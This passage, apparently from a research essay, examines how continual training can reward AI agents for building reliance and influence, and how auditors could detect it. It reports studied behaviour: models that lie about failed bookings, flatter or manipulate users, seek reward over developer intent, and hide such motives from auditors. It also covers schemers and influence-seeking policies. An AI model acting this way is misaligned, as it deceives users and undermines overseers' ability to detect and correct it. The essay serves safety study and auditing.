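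V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s))

Here *r* is the fare, s′ is the situation at the destination and *d* is the length of the ride. The factor γ discounts later earnings, and α sets how far the estimate moves.

The expression in brackets also measures how good the match is. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, a driver in Oakland at 7 am expects to earn $225. Without the discount, a $45 ride that ends where drivers expect another $200 is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 more than the driver's average prospects. A $45 ride that ends where drivers expect only $150 would be worth $30 less than average.

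Each update covers only one ride, but V(s′) includes what drivers tend to earn on the rides after that. Lyft can therefore credit a match with effects that are hours away without waiting for them.

Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off for entire regions, because using it for only half the users would have affected the other half too, by changing where drivers went. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft needed test periods of more than four hours. The system led to 13% fewer requests for which Lyft could find no driver. Azagirre and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

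The positions of Lyft's drivers are a kind of stock, because earlier matches determine them and they affect later earnings. Lyft wants its system to improve that stock. A firm that used the same method for purchasing could end up rewarding its system for building up a stock the firm doesn't want, such as the system's own influence.

### Why a one-step reward gives no credit for existing influence

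Suppose the firm updates the purchasing agent after each weekly pick and uses only that week's reward. The agent's parameters θ determine π(a | s), the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The situation includes everything already in place when the agent chooses, such as the stock of influence. To raise the expected reward, the firm changes θ in the direction of the policy gradient:

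∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

R(s, a) is the reward, and ∇ log π(a | s) is a direction of change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. Each update moves θ in that direction in proportion to the reward, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative.

In the purchasing example, the week's reward is

R = b + 0.01 · z − 0.1 · a

where *z* is the stock of influence, *a* is 1 if the agent makes a reliance-building pick and 0 if it does not, and *b* covers everything else. The stock comes from earlier weeks, so the current pick cannot change its effect on this week's reward. In any given situation, its expected contribution to the gradient is

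0.01 · z · Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = 0.01 · z · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0.01 · z · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has a gradient of zero. The stock raises the reward by the same amount after every possible action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

For example, suppose the agent makes reliance-building picks half the time and a single parameter controls how often. An update then adds half the reward to the parameter after such a pick and subtracts half the reward after any other pick. After a year of weekly picks, the stock is worth about 0.33 a week, so with *b* at zero the reward is 0.23 after a reliance-building pick and 0.33 otherwise. The average change is

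½ · ½ · 0.23 − ½ · ½ · 0.33 = −0.025

With no stock, the two rewards would be −0.1 and 0, and the average change would again be −0.025. One-step training discourages reliance by the same amount no matter how much reliance the agent has already built.

This result holds only on average. In a week when the stock makes the reward high, an update will reinforce whatever the agent happened to pick, and these errors cancel out only over many updates. The result also covers only what this reward teaches. Earlier training on short tasks might already have given an agent a habit of investing in later results.

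A change in θ also changes which situations the agent will face later, because its picks add to the stock. The one-step gradient leaves out this effect. The objective that Behdin and colleagues give for Cursor Tab averages over a fixed distribution of situations, although earlier suggestions may well change the code and habits present for later ones. Training that ignores the effect on later situations gives the agent no credit for it, but at least three common practices can restore the credit.

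### A longer credit window

Continual training can reward influence most directly by crediting a pick with later rewards. In the earlier calculation, the gains from a reliance-building pick overtook its loss at 12 weeks. Training with a credit window of 12 weeks or more will therefore favour reliance, although the advantage is at first tiny compared with the noise.

The threshold depends on the cost of the pick. If the cost were 0.02 instead of 0.1, a three-week window would be enough to make the pick worthwhile, and if it were zero, any window that included the following week would be enough. Cursor's present feedback window is well short of 12 weeks, but the purchasing example uses invented numbers, so nobody can infer a safe window for coding agents from it.

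Many training methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor instead of using a sharp cut-off. If the factor applies once a week, building reliance increases total discounted reward when the factor is above about 0.926.

With a method like Lyft's, the purchasing firm could credit a pick without waiting 12 weeks. Suppose its value estimates are based partly on the share of orders that go through the agent's own channel. Once the system has learned that a higher share tends to precede higher rewards, it can credit a pick with the expected gain as soon as the share rises. Behdin and colleagues recommend something similar when rewards arrive too late to trace directly, since an agent may still learn from differences in the estimated value of the situations it reaches. A firm that started recording its reliance on the agent for monitoring would have to keep that measure out of the value estimates,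 or the agent could learn to increase it.

### Selection among versions that keep their own users

A vendor can also use an outer loop to reward long-term results without changing the credit window. An outer loop is any process that selects or adjusts models based on their performance over a longer period than the training of single actions covers.

Suppose the vendor runs two versions of the purchasing agent, each at a different group of firms. One builds reliance with every weekly pick and the other never does, and one-step training has not yet removed the difference. After 12 weeks, the stock of reliance at the first version's firms adds about 0.108 to the weekly reward, more than the 0.1 that the current pick subtracts. If the vendor then replaces the lower-scoring version with a copy of the higher-scoring one, this will tend to spread the habit of building reliance, even if the vendor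 compares only the latest week's rewards. If the vendor compares total rewards since the start, the first version takes the lead after 25 weeks.

Selection has this effect because each version stays with the firms where it built its stock. If the vendor swapped the two groups of firms every week, both versions would benefit from the same stock, and building it would only put the version that did so at a disadvantage.

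An ordinary A/B test can act as an outer loop if it runs long enough and users stay with the version they started with. Cursor's plan to tailor versions to particular organisations would also keep a model with the same users. Keeping the same users gives the model's earlier effects on them more time to show up in its results, though this is not a problem by itself.

### When present picks indicate the existing stock

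The policy-gradient argument assumes that the firm updates the same version of the agent that made the picks. If the firm combines records from different versions, a pick that builds reliance may look good only because it tends to come from a version that has already built a large stock of reliance.

Suppose versions A and B run at equal numbers of firms, and A makes reliance-building picks 90% of the time and B 10%. Once the stocks level off, they add 0.45 a week at A's firms and 0.05 at B's.

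| Average reward | Version A's firms | Version B's firms | All firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a reliance-building pick | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| After any other pick | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In each group, building reliance lowers the average reward by 0.1. In the combined records, it appears to raise the average reward by 0.22, because 90% of the choices to build reliance were made at firms where the stock was already large. A model trained to imitate the choices with the highest average reward would learn to build reliance.

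A vendor can avoid this mistake by training only on fresh data from the current version. Cursor releases new versions so often partly to do this, though its stated reason is that older data make training harder. *CLaaS*, a prototype by Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), reuses older records but reweights them by how likely the current version would be to act the same way. It also limits the size of these corrections to keep training stable, so they are only approximate. In the system's one small trial, an attacking model tried to make Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, break its instructions in 100 simulated scenarios. Training raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B followed its instructions from 27.2% to 75.2%.

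A model might make the same mistake when it learns without any reward. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model write down general lessons from its past attempts, then train it to act as if those lessons were in its prompt. They tested the method only on two text games. A purchasing agent that reviewed its old orders this way could notice that orders through its own channel run smoothly and conclude that it should use the channel more. The lesson could draw on orders from any period, so no credit window would apply.

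### A game against one's own past

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in very simple systems that changing the training method can have this kind of effect even when the reward stays the same. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would raise performance but the learner acts as though it would not. They asked whether an outer loop can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides.

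Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. In each round it cooperates or defects and receives the following reward:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent receives 0 a round if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects. Cooperating is like making a reliance-building pick, because it gives up reward now for more later. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents on the current round's reward alone and wanted them to defect, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

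With ordinary training, the agents almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. It ranked the agents only by their reward in the last round of each interval, yet large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. An agent that switches from cooperation to defection scores 1/2 once, but if it keeps defecting, it scores −1/2 in every later round and falls behind agents that cooperate.

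In a second test, a model had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict the next time. Models trained with population-based training often guessed above 0.5, which made their current prediction worse but a later one easier, while models trained without it did not.

Krueger and colleagues tried to distinguish between two explanations. In one experiment, the outer loop adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward over the last *T* rounds. The agents learned to cooperate only when *T* was greater than 1, as expected if the longer window caused the cooperation.

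The other experiment had no outer loop. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and they considered only the current round. If an agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent should defect. But an agent tends to repeat its previous choice, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This correlation can make cooperation look as good as defection or better.

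In three of the first five runs the paper presents, the agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, and some still did so when the experiment ran for 50,000 rounds. However, the researchers had given every agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and had started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that correlation can mislead a short-sighted learner, but not how often this would happen in practice.

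### Rotating the agents

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves the agents between copies of the environment, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent comes next. In the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction task, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. It also stopped every Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of only 10 agents with replacement after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

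The remedy did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where a small neural network learned to predict which article a user would choose. By design, showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning about its users, but also by changing their interests or driving away those who were hard to predict.

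Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed the users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the users' changes.

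Rotating the systems between groups of users had no significant effect on these changes, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think rotation does not suit this case because the groups become more different over time, so what works for one may not work for another.

Firms that buy supplies would probably differ in the same way. Rotating versions of a vendor's purchasing agent among firms would also interrupt useful work, since each version would keep moving to unfamiliar firms. Rotation would achieve nothing if the vendor had only one version, because the same model would build the stock and benefit from it everywhere.

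### Training on users' approval

Krueger and colleagues' systems were tiny compared with language models. Later research with language models has looked mainly at shorter-term influence on the people who provide the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with other language models playing the users, which rated the conversations. Training then made the model more likely to respond in the ways that had earned high ratings.

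The original model behaved well in most of the conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users their booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error. It learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because the simulated users rewarded encouragement.

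One group of conversations involved a slightly delayed effect. Users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. A user who went ahead enjoyed it and might then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Two turns were enough for training to reward the model for changing what a user did, though Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

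In the next experiment, only some of the therapy users were willing to reward harmful advice. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Checking a random sample of conversations could also have missed most of the problem.

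Safety measures helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, in some cases up to 75% of the total, which improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour very little. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead, with remarks that could each pass as ordinary advice, such as asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.

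Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, which comes closer to Krueger and colleagues' question. They found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. But the training was unstable, and they concluded that their method did not learn well enough over longer periods. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve, though their experiment is not evidence for or against this.

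A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check.

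OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the new version three days later.

The GPT-4o case shows that users' approval can push a widely used model in a direction its developer does not want. It is weaker evidence about accumulated influence, because users rated individual responses and OpenAI could see the change in those responses within days. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was rewarded for lasting effects on its users.

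The proposed solution could change that. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would heavily weight long-term user satisfaction. This would help against flattery that users later regret, but it would also lengthen the credit window, and satisfaction can stay high for reasons other than good advice. A user who has lost the habit of asking friends or looking things up may be very satisfied with ChatGPT six months later.

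## Whether training can reinforce effects that an auditor cannot find

A longer credit window can reward an agent for making people depend on it, but only if the gain affects the rewards used in training. This condition raises a serious objection to the idea that hidden action survives in a fully logged agent. Training uses logged actions and rewards, and an auditor can analyse the same records. If the effect of a reliance-building pick is strong enough for training to reinforce, the auditor should be able to find it.

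### The same data and the same noise

A short calculation for the purchasing agent makes the objection exact. Suppose the agent makes a pick that builds reliance with probability *p*, and that this pick raises the total reward within the credit window by δ on average. The total also varies by chance, with standard deviation σ. Assume also that a single parameter controls how often the agent makes such picks, and that training subtracts the average reward before each update, as is common.

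As long as *p* changes little, *n* orders push the parameter towards reliance by n · p(1 − p) · δ on average. Chance moves it up or down by about σ · √(n · p(1 − p)). The learning rate multiplies both amounts, so it drops out of their ratio, which is

(δ / σ) · √(n · p(1 − p))

The auditor compares the average reward after the two kinds of pick. The true difference is δ, and her estimate of it has a standard error of σ / √(n · p(1 − p)). Dividing δ by this standard error gives the same expression, so relative to the noise, her evidence is exactly as strong as training's push.

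Suppose a vendor trains with a credit window of 26 weeks and uses one pick from each of many firms. The pick raises the total reward by 0.104, while ordinary variation over 26 weeks has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. By the usual sample-size formula, the auditor needs about 37,700 picks of each kind. With that many, training's average movement towards reliance is 2.8 times the typical movement due to chance. With only 1,200 of each kind, the ratio is 0.5. The auditor will then probably find nothing, and training will move towards reliance 69% of the time and away from it the other 31%.

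If training has already changed the agent's habits, the auditor can look for the change by giving the old and new versions the same test orders. About 390 orders per version are enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in picks that build reliance, no matter how small their effect on reward is.

### Knowing what to look for

All of this assumes that the auditor already suspects reliance. Training can reinforce an effect that nobody suspects, because it adjusts every parameter in whichever direction increases reward. An auditor who didn't suspect a particular effect would have to test many patterns in the log, such as particular suppliers, order forms or phrases. If she ran a million tests at the 5% level and no pattern had any effect, she would still get about 50,000 false alarms.

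The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a million tests, a pattern counts as significant only if chance would produce such a result five times in 100 million. The estimate must then lie 5.45 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. To keep an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the auditor needs more data by a factor of

((5.45 + 0.84) / (1.96 + 0.84))² ≈ 5.05

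| Patterns tested | Standard errors required for significance | Data needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 6.57 | 7.0 |

The required sample grows slowly as the auditor runs more tests, because the tails of a bell curve thin out so fast that a slightly higher threshold removes many false alarms. Witte, Elston and Cardon (2000), in *On the Relative Sample Size Required for Multiple Comparisons*, showed that it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests. Tseng and Shao (2012), in *Sample Size Growth with an Increasing Number of Comparisons*, derived an approximation for large numbers of tests, n ≈ (2/Δ²) · ln(M/α), where M is the number of tests, α is the overall error rate and Δ is the standardised effect size. They also found that the sample may not need to grow at all if the auditor accepts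 that a fixed share of her findings will be false and a constant proportion of the patterns she tests is real.

Geneticists already search this way. They test variants across the whole genome for links to a disease or trait. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains that their usual significance threshold corrects for a million independent tests. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, early studies with ordinary thresholds often failed to replicate. A 2007 study with a much stricter threshold reported 21 links between genes and diseases, and other researchers have since replicated nearly all of them. Studies of traits that depend on many small genetic effects, such as height, have used more than 100,000 people.

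For the purchasing agent, an auditor searching a million patterns needs about 190,000 picks of each kind, up from 37,700. A large vendor might have that many. A pattern that appears in 1% of orders takes about 25 times as many orders in total to detect as one that appears in half of them. But rarity slows training by the same factor, so it gives the agent no advantage over the auditor.

A harder problem is including the right pattern among the patterns to test. If the log records 1,000 yes-or-no features of each order, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations of ten features. Correcting for that many tests would require only about 16 times as much data as a single test if the combinations were equally common, but running them all is infeasible.

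Some patterns may have no description that a person would think of. In subliminal learning, one language model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on such data, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that standard checks of the training data would miss this signal, but they found that the gradients, the changes the data would make to a model's parameters, correlated with the trait they had given the first model.

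The paper on LoRA disputes how general the effect is. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. These experiments involve one model learning from another's output, not an agent learning from delayed rewards. They still suggest that an auditor may need to do more than read the data, such as train and examine a copy of the model.

Hidden action can go undetected because nobody thought of the right test, even though the records contain the evidence. An auditor with a better list of tests, or with access to the model's gradients, could find it.

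### Many faint pushes

Training can accumulate an effect that is too small for an auditor to detect reliably in a single round. Suppose each round uses 1,200 picks of each kind, so the push is half the size of the noise in each round. An auditor who tests one round has only about an 8% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the picks had no effect. But the updates from each round add up in the model's parameters. After 36 rounds, the push has grown 36-fold and the typical noise only sixfold, so the push is three times the noise.

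The auditor can also keep a running total. If she compares picks within each version of the agent and then combines all 36 rounds, her estimate is also about three standard errors from zero. That gives her roughly an 85% chance of a significant result. Training gains an advantage over her only if the firm deletes old logs or audits each version from scratch. A firm might do either for ordinary reasons, such as privacy rules or storage costs.

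Combining results is harder when the pushes affect many different habits. Suppose each of 400 habits builds a little reliance, and the ratio for each is only 0.5 over the entire record. Training will move about 277 of them towards reliance and 123 away from it, so the agent will clearly drift towards reliance overall. An auditor who tests each habit separately, with a correction for 400 tests, will most likely find none of them.

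If the auditor could add the habits together, the evidence would be overwhelming, at about ten standard errors. But to count them all in the same direction, she would first have to know which version of each habit builds reliance. Training can reinforce the habits without that information. In this case, hidden action persists until the firm can measure how much each choice adds to its dependence, even though the log already contains everything else.

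### Finding the gain without finding the harm

Suppose the auditor proves that orders placed through the agent's own channel raise savings and punctuality over the next six months. She will probably report this as good news, and the firm may tell the agent to use the channel more.

The symmetry between training and auditing holds only for the pick's effect on the reward, because training uses no other effect. The firm's loss comes from the pick's effect on the firm's ability to switch, which no recorded series measures. In the earlier example, each pick saved the firm $100 and cost it $150 in lost flexibility. With records of a billion orders, the auditor could estimate the $100 saving to within a few cents but would still have no data on the $150 loss.

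*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crime or increasing someone's wealth on paper, but much less well for preventing crime or increasing someone's effective control over resources. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. He predicts that people will correct the measures for a while, but that eventually the corrections will also require trial and error on some easily measured goal.

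In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson objected that a system that learns by trial and error has to make noticeable errors, and that people would have to correct it many times before it found a method they couldn't see. For example, a system whose goal is to reduce crime statistics might lengthen the forms for reporting a crime, and people would soon realise what it was doing. Hobson therefore expected only moderate conflicts between such systems' goals and people's, no worse than those in modern capitalism.

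This is a good reason to expect warning signs when the early attempts are crude. It is less reassuring about the purchasing agent, because even its first reliance-building pick produces no failure to correct. Of the replies to the symmetry objection, this one most clearly leaves hidden action in place. The firm can see what the agent did and can even prove that those actions raised the reward, but it cannot prove that they harmed the firm, even with more data of the same kind.

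### Habits from shorter tasks

An agent may also have learned to build reliance before it reaches the firm, whereas the symmetry objection assumes that it can learn this only from the slow gains that reliance brings. In an hour-long training task, for example, an agent might do better if it first obtains wider permissions or persuades other agents to send their requests through it. The benefit arrives before the task ends, so training can easily reinforce the behavior. If the habit carries over to purchasing, the agent will make picks that build reliance from its first day, and the firm's records will not show that training reinforced them. A one-step reward at the firm would discourage the habit, but only if the firm kept training the agent.

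The second part of Christiano's essay makes a more general argument of this kind. Machine learning tries a huge number of policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. Some policies might aim to gain influence. Once such a policy understands its situation well enough, it will score well in training, because good performance is an effective way to gain influence. When a commenter questioned this, Christiano gave the example of a capable policy whose very long-run goal is paperclips. It could work out that it needs a good training score first, and training would then select it even if it never received a reward for paperclips.

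Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for worry is that many different goals would make influence useful, while the developer's intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes a model gradually, so the model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if it still understands the intended goal imperfectly at that point, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score just as well as a better understanding would. He thought influence-seeking would very plausibly appear by default, but that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

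Removing the behaviour would be difficult because, if people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano uses "influence" to mean any form of control, including control of the military, which is much broader than a purchasing agent's control over ordering channels. He confirmed this meaning in the comments after the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a news article had mistaken it for social persuasion.

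### Fitness-seeking

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has developed this idea into what it calls the behavioural selection model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarises it. The model treats a motivation as a pattern in an AI's reasoning that training and later checks can strengthen or remove. A motivation is fit if the behaviour it causes leads the developer to keep it in the deployed system. Three kinds of motivation could all produce behaviour that is close to the fittest possible:

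- Fitness-seekers aim for selection itself, or for something that leads directly to it, such as a high reward.
- Schemers want selection as a means to something else, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that happen to produce the right behaviour when combined.

All three behave almost identically in training, so the rewards cannot determine which one emerges. That must depend on other factors, such as how simple each motivation is. Redwood Research suggests that schemers may be at a disadvantage because they need an extra step of reasoning, from the long-term goal to the training score. If that step never affects behaviour in training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

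Fitness-seekers can differ greatly in how far ahead they look. A reward-seeker cares about the current episode, the set of actions that share one reward. If the purchasing agent were a reward-seeker and each episode lasted a week, it would avoid reliance-building picks, because they lower that week's reward by 0.1. With a 26-week episode, it would make those picks once it worked out that they increase reward over the whole episode. An agent that seeks to remain in use might make them regardless of the credit window, if it expected the firm to keep an agent that is hard to replace.

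A pure reward-seeker would also be easier for developers to notice than an agent that seeks to remain in use. The reward-seeker might reveal itself if developers credibly offered it a high reward for doing something harmful. The other agent would refuse, because accepting could lead to its removal. Redwood Research therefore warns that developers who keep training away the misbehaviour they notice may end up with agents whose motivations are harder to notice.

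Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers the effects of also training models on real use. If developers reward each action for its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, a model may come to treat the deployment as one long episode. It could then coordinate actions that would otherwise have aimed at separate rewards. The essay also argues that fitness-seekers need very little data to change their behaviour, because they only have to update their beliefs about what earns a reward. A developer might redirect one just by describing a new reward in its instructions.

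In the earlier calculation, trial and error needed tens of thousands of picks before the push towards reliance stood out from the noise. A reward-seeking agent that knew its reward depended on the firm's satisfaction in six months could reason its way to the same picks without any of that data, so it would no longer face the same limit as the auditor. The auditor could also reason about what such an agent would do under a given reward, but she would be relying on her understanding of incentives, with little help from the records.

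Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, and *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that such motivations will arise. Developers might prevent them with inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training to exploit flaws in the reward. Exploiting them then counts as following instructions, so the model can score well without learning to put reward ahead of what its developers want.

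### Evidence that training can produce a general motive

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests whether training makes models follow reward more generally. A model that follows its grader, the automated process that scores it in training, looks just like one that follows its developer as long as grader and developer prefer the same behaviour. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict.

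The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

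To check the method, they first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. Comparisons that did not involve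 the grader showed little or no change.

A separate comparison used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Training a version of it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In these tests, a late version of o3 could act very differently because of what it believed would earn reward, before receiving any reward in the new situation. This supports one part of the argument about motives by making it more plausible that an agent could start building reliance before any slow gain had reinforced it. But the tests covered short tasks with a clear grader, and none measured whether a model tries to gain lasting influence. Højmark and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and that the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Their method cannot show whether a model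 values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### From hidden action to hidden motive

If an agent builds reliance because of a motive it learned elsewhere, the firm can still see every pick in the log and forbid those it recognises as harmful, but it cannot see why the agent made its picks. Economists would call this hidden information, because the firm lacks knowledge about the agent itself rather than its conduct. This matters most when conditions change, since two agents with identical records may behave differently once the firm lengthens the credit window or gives them more authority.

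A model's written reasoning may reveal a motive but is not a complete record. Højmark and colleagues report that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. An auditor looking for such a motive will need to examine the model's internal activity or test how its choices change with its beliefs, because a longer log of its purchases would not show the motive.

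## Measuring influence and changing the reward

A firm can measure an agent's influence without knowing the agent's motives. The purchase log records only what happened with the agent in place, so the firm also has to find out, or estimate, what would happen without it.

### Inventories and drills

The easiest method is an inventory of what the agent controls and who relies on it. The inventory might show that 45 of the firm's 50 products now go through the agent's channel, but it wouldn't show how hard it would be to move them back. Staff who haven't placed an order for a year can't reliably estimate that difficulty.

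A drill gives better evidence. The firm picks five products at random, asks its staff to buy them for a week without the agent, and records how long the preparation takes. If each product takes a day, moving all 50 would take about 50 days, on top of the 10 days it would have taken to replace the agent at the start. This estimate assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of products, and it would be too low if one experienced employee handled all five in the drill but could not have handled 50.

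### Groups that never use the agent

A vendor could randomly assign some firms to use the agent and others to keep doing their own buying for a year or more. Comparing the groups at the end shows the agent's total effect on anything both groups record, including effects that took months to build up. The comparison can't separate better buying from reliance, because both raise savings.

The vendor could separate them by switching the agent off everywhere for a week at the end. Firms that have lost the ability to buy for themselves should then do worse than firms that never had the agent. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 firms in each group, by the usual sample-size formula. This test measures something close to what the purchasing agent's reward leaves out.

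The test's main weakness is that the firms that depend most on the agent are the most likely to refuse to switch it off, and leaving them out makes the test understate the loss. Firms can also postpone their difficult orders until the agent returns. The comparison still misses effects that reach both groups equally, such as a higher market price. And if suppliers redesign their ordering systems around AI agents, even a firm that never used one will no longer show what buying was like without them.

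### Switching back and forth

A switchback test alternates two systems over time in the same place, so each system's results include its effects on everyone there. Lyft tested its matching system this way. The method suited Lyft because most effects settled within hours of each switch. Behdin and colleagues link the extensive testing before the worldwide release to the difficulty of trusting an algorithm that can update itself.

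The purchasing agent's influence takes about 34 weeks to halve, so a switchback test would give a badly misleading answer. Suppose a firm alternates weekly between a version that always builds reliance and one that never does. Let z₁ be the stock of influence at the start of a week with the reliance-building version, and z₂ the stock at the start of a week with the other. Once the pattern settles down,

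z₂ = 0.98 · z₁ + 1

z₁ = 0.98 · z₂

The solution is z₁ ≈ 24.7 and z₂ ≈ 25.3, so the stock adds about 0.25 to the reward every week, whichever version is running. The reliance-building version also immediately lowers the reward by 0.1, so it does worse in the test by 0.105 a week. If the firm used that version permanently, the stock would level off at 50 units and the version would do better by 0.4 a week. Lengthening the blocks to half a year would only reduce the average loss measured in the test to 0.094.

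Both results are correct, because the versions share one stock in the switchback test and each keeps its own in permanent groups. A vendor that ran both tests could use the difference, about 0.5 a week, as an estimate of the effect of accumulated influence. The estimate would also include harmless accumulation, such as a version's growing knowledge of a firm's needs.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

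A firm that doesn't want to wait a year might try to predict the result from the first few weeks. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) cites a discussion of experiments at technology companies that ranked measuring long-term effects as the top concern, since most of those experiments last two weeks or less.

Their method combines two sets of data. An experiment records who received a treatment and some early results, which they call surrogates. Older records contain the same early results together with the late outcome, but need not show who received any treatment. Researchers use the older records to estimate the average late outcome Y for people with early results S and background X:

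index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the treated and untreated averages is the estimated long-term effect. For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If graduation rates in the older records are 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra reading point, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 · 0.5 + 2 · 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

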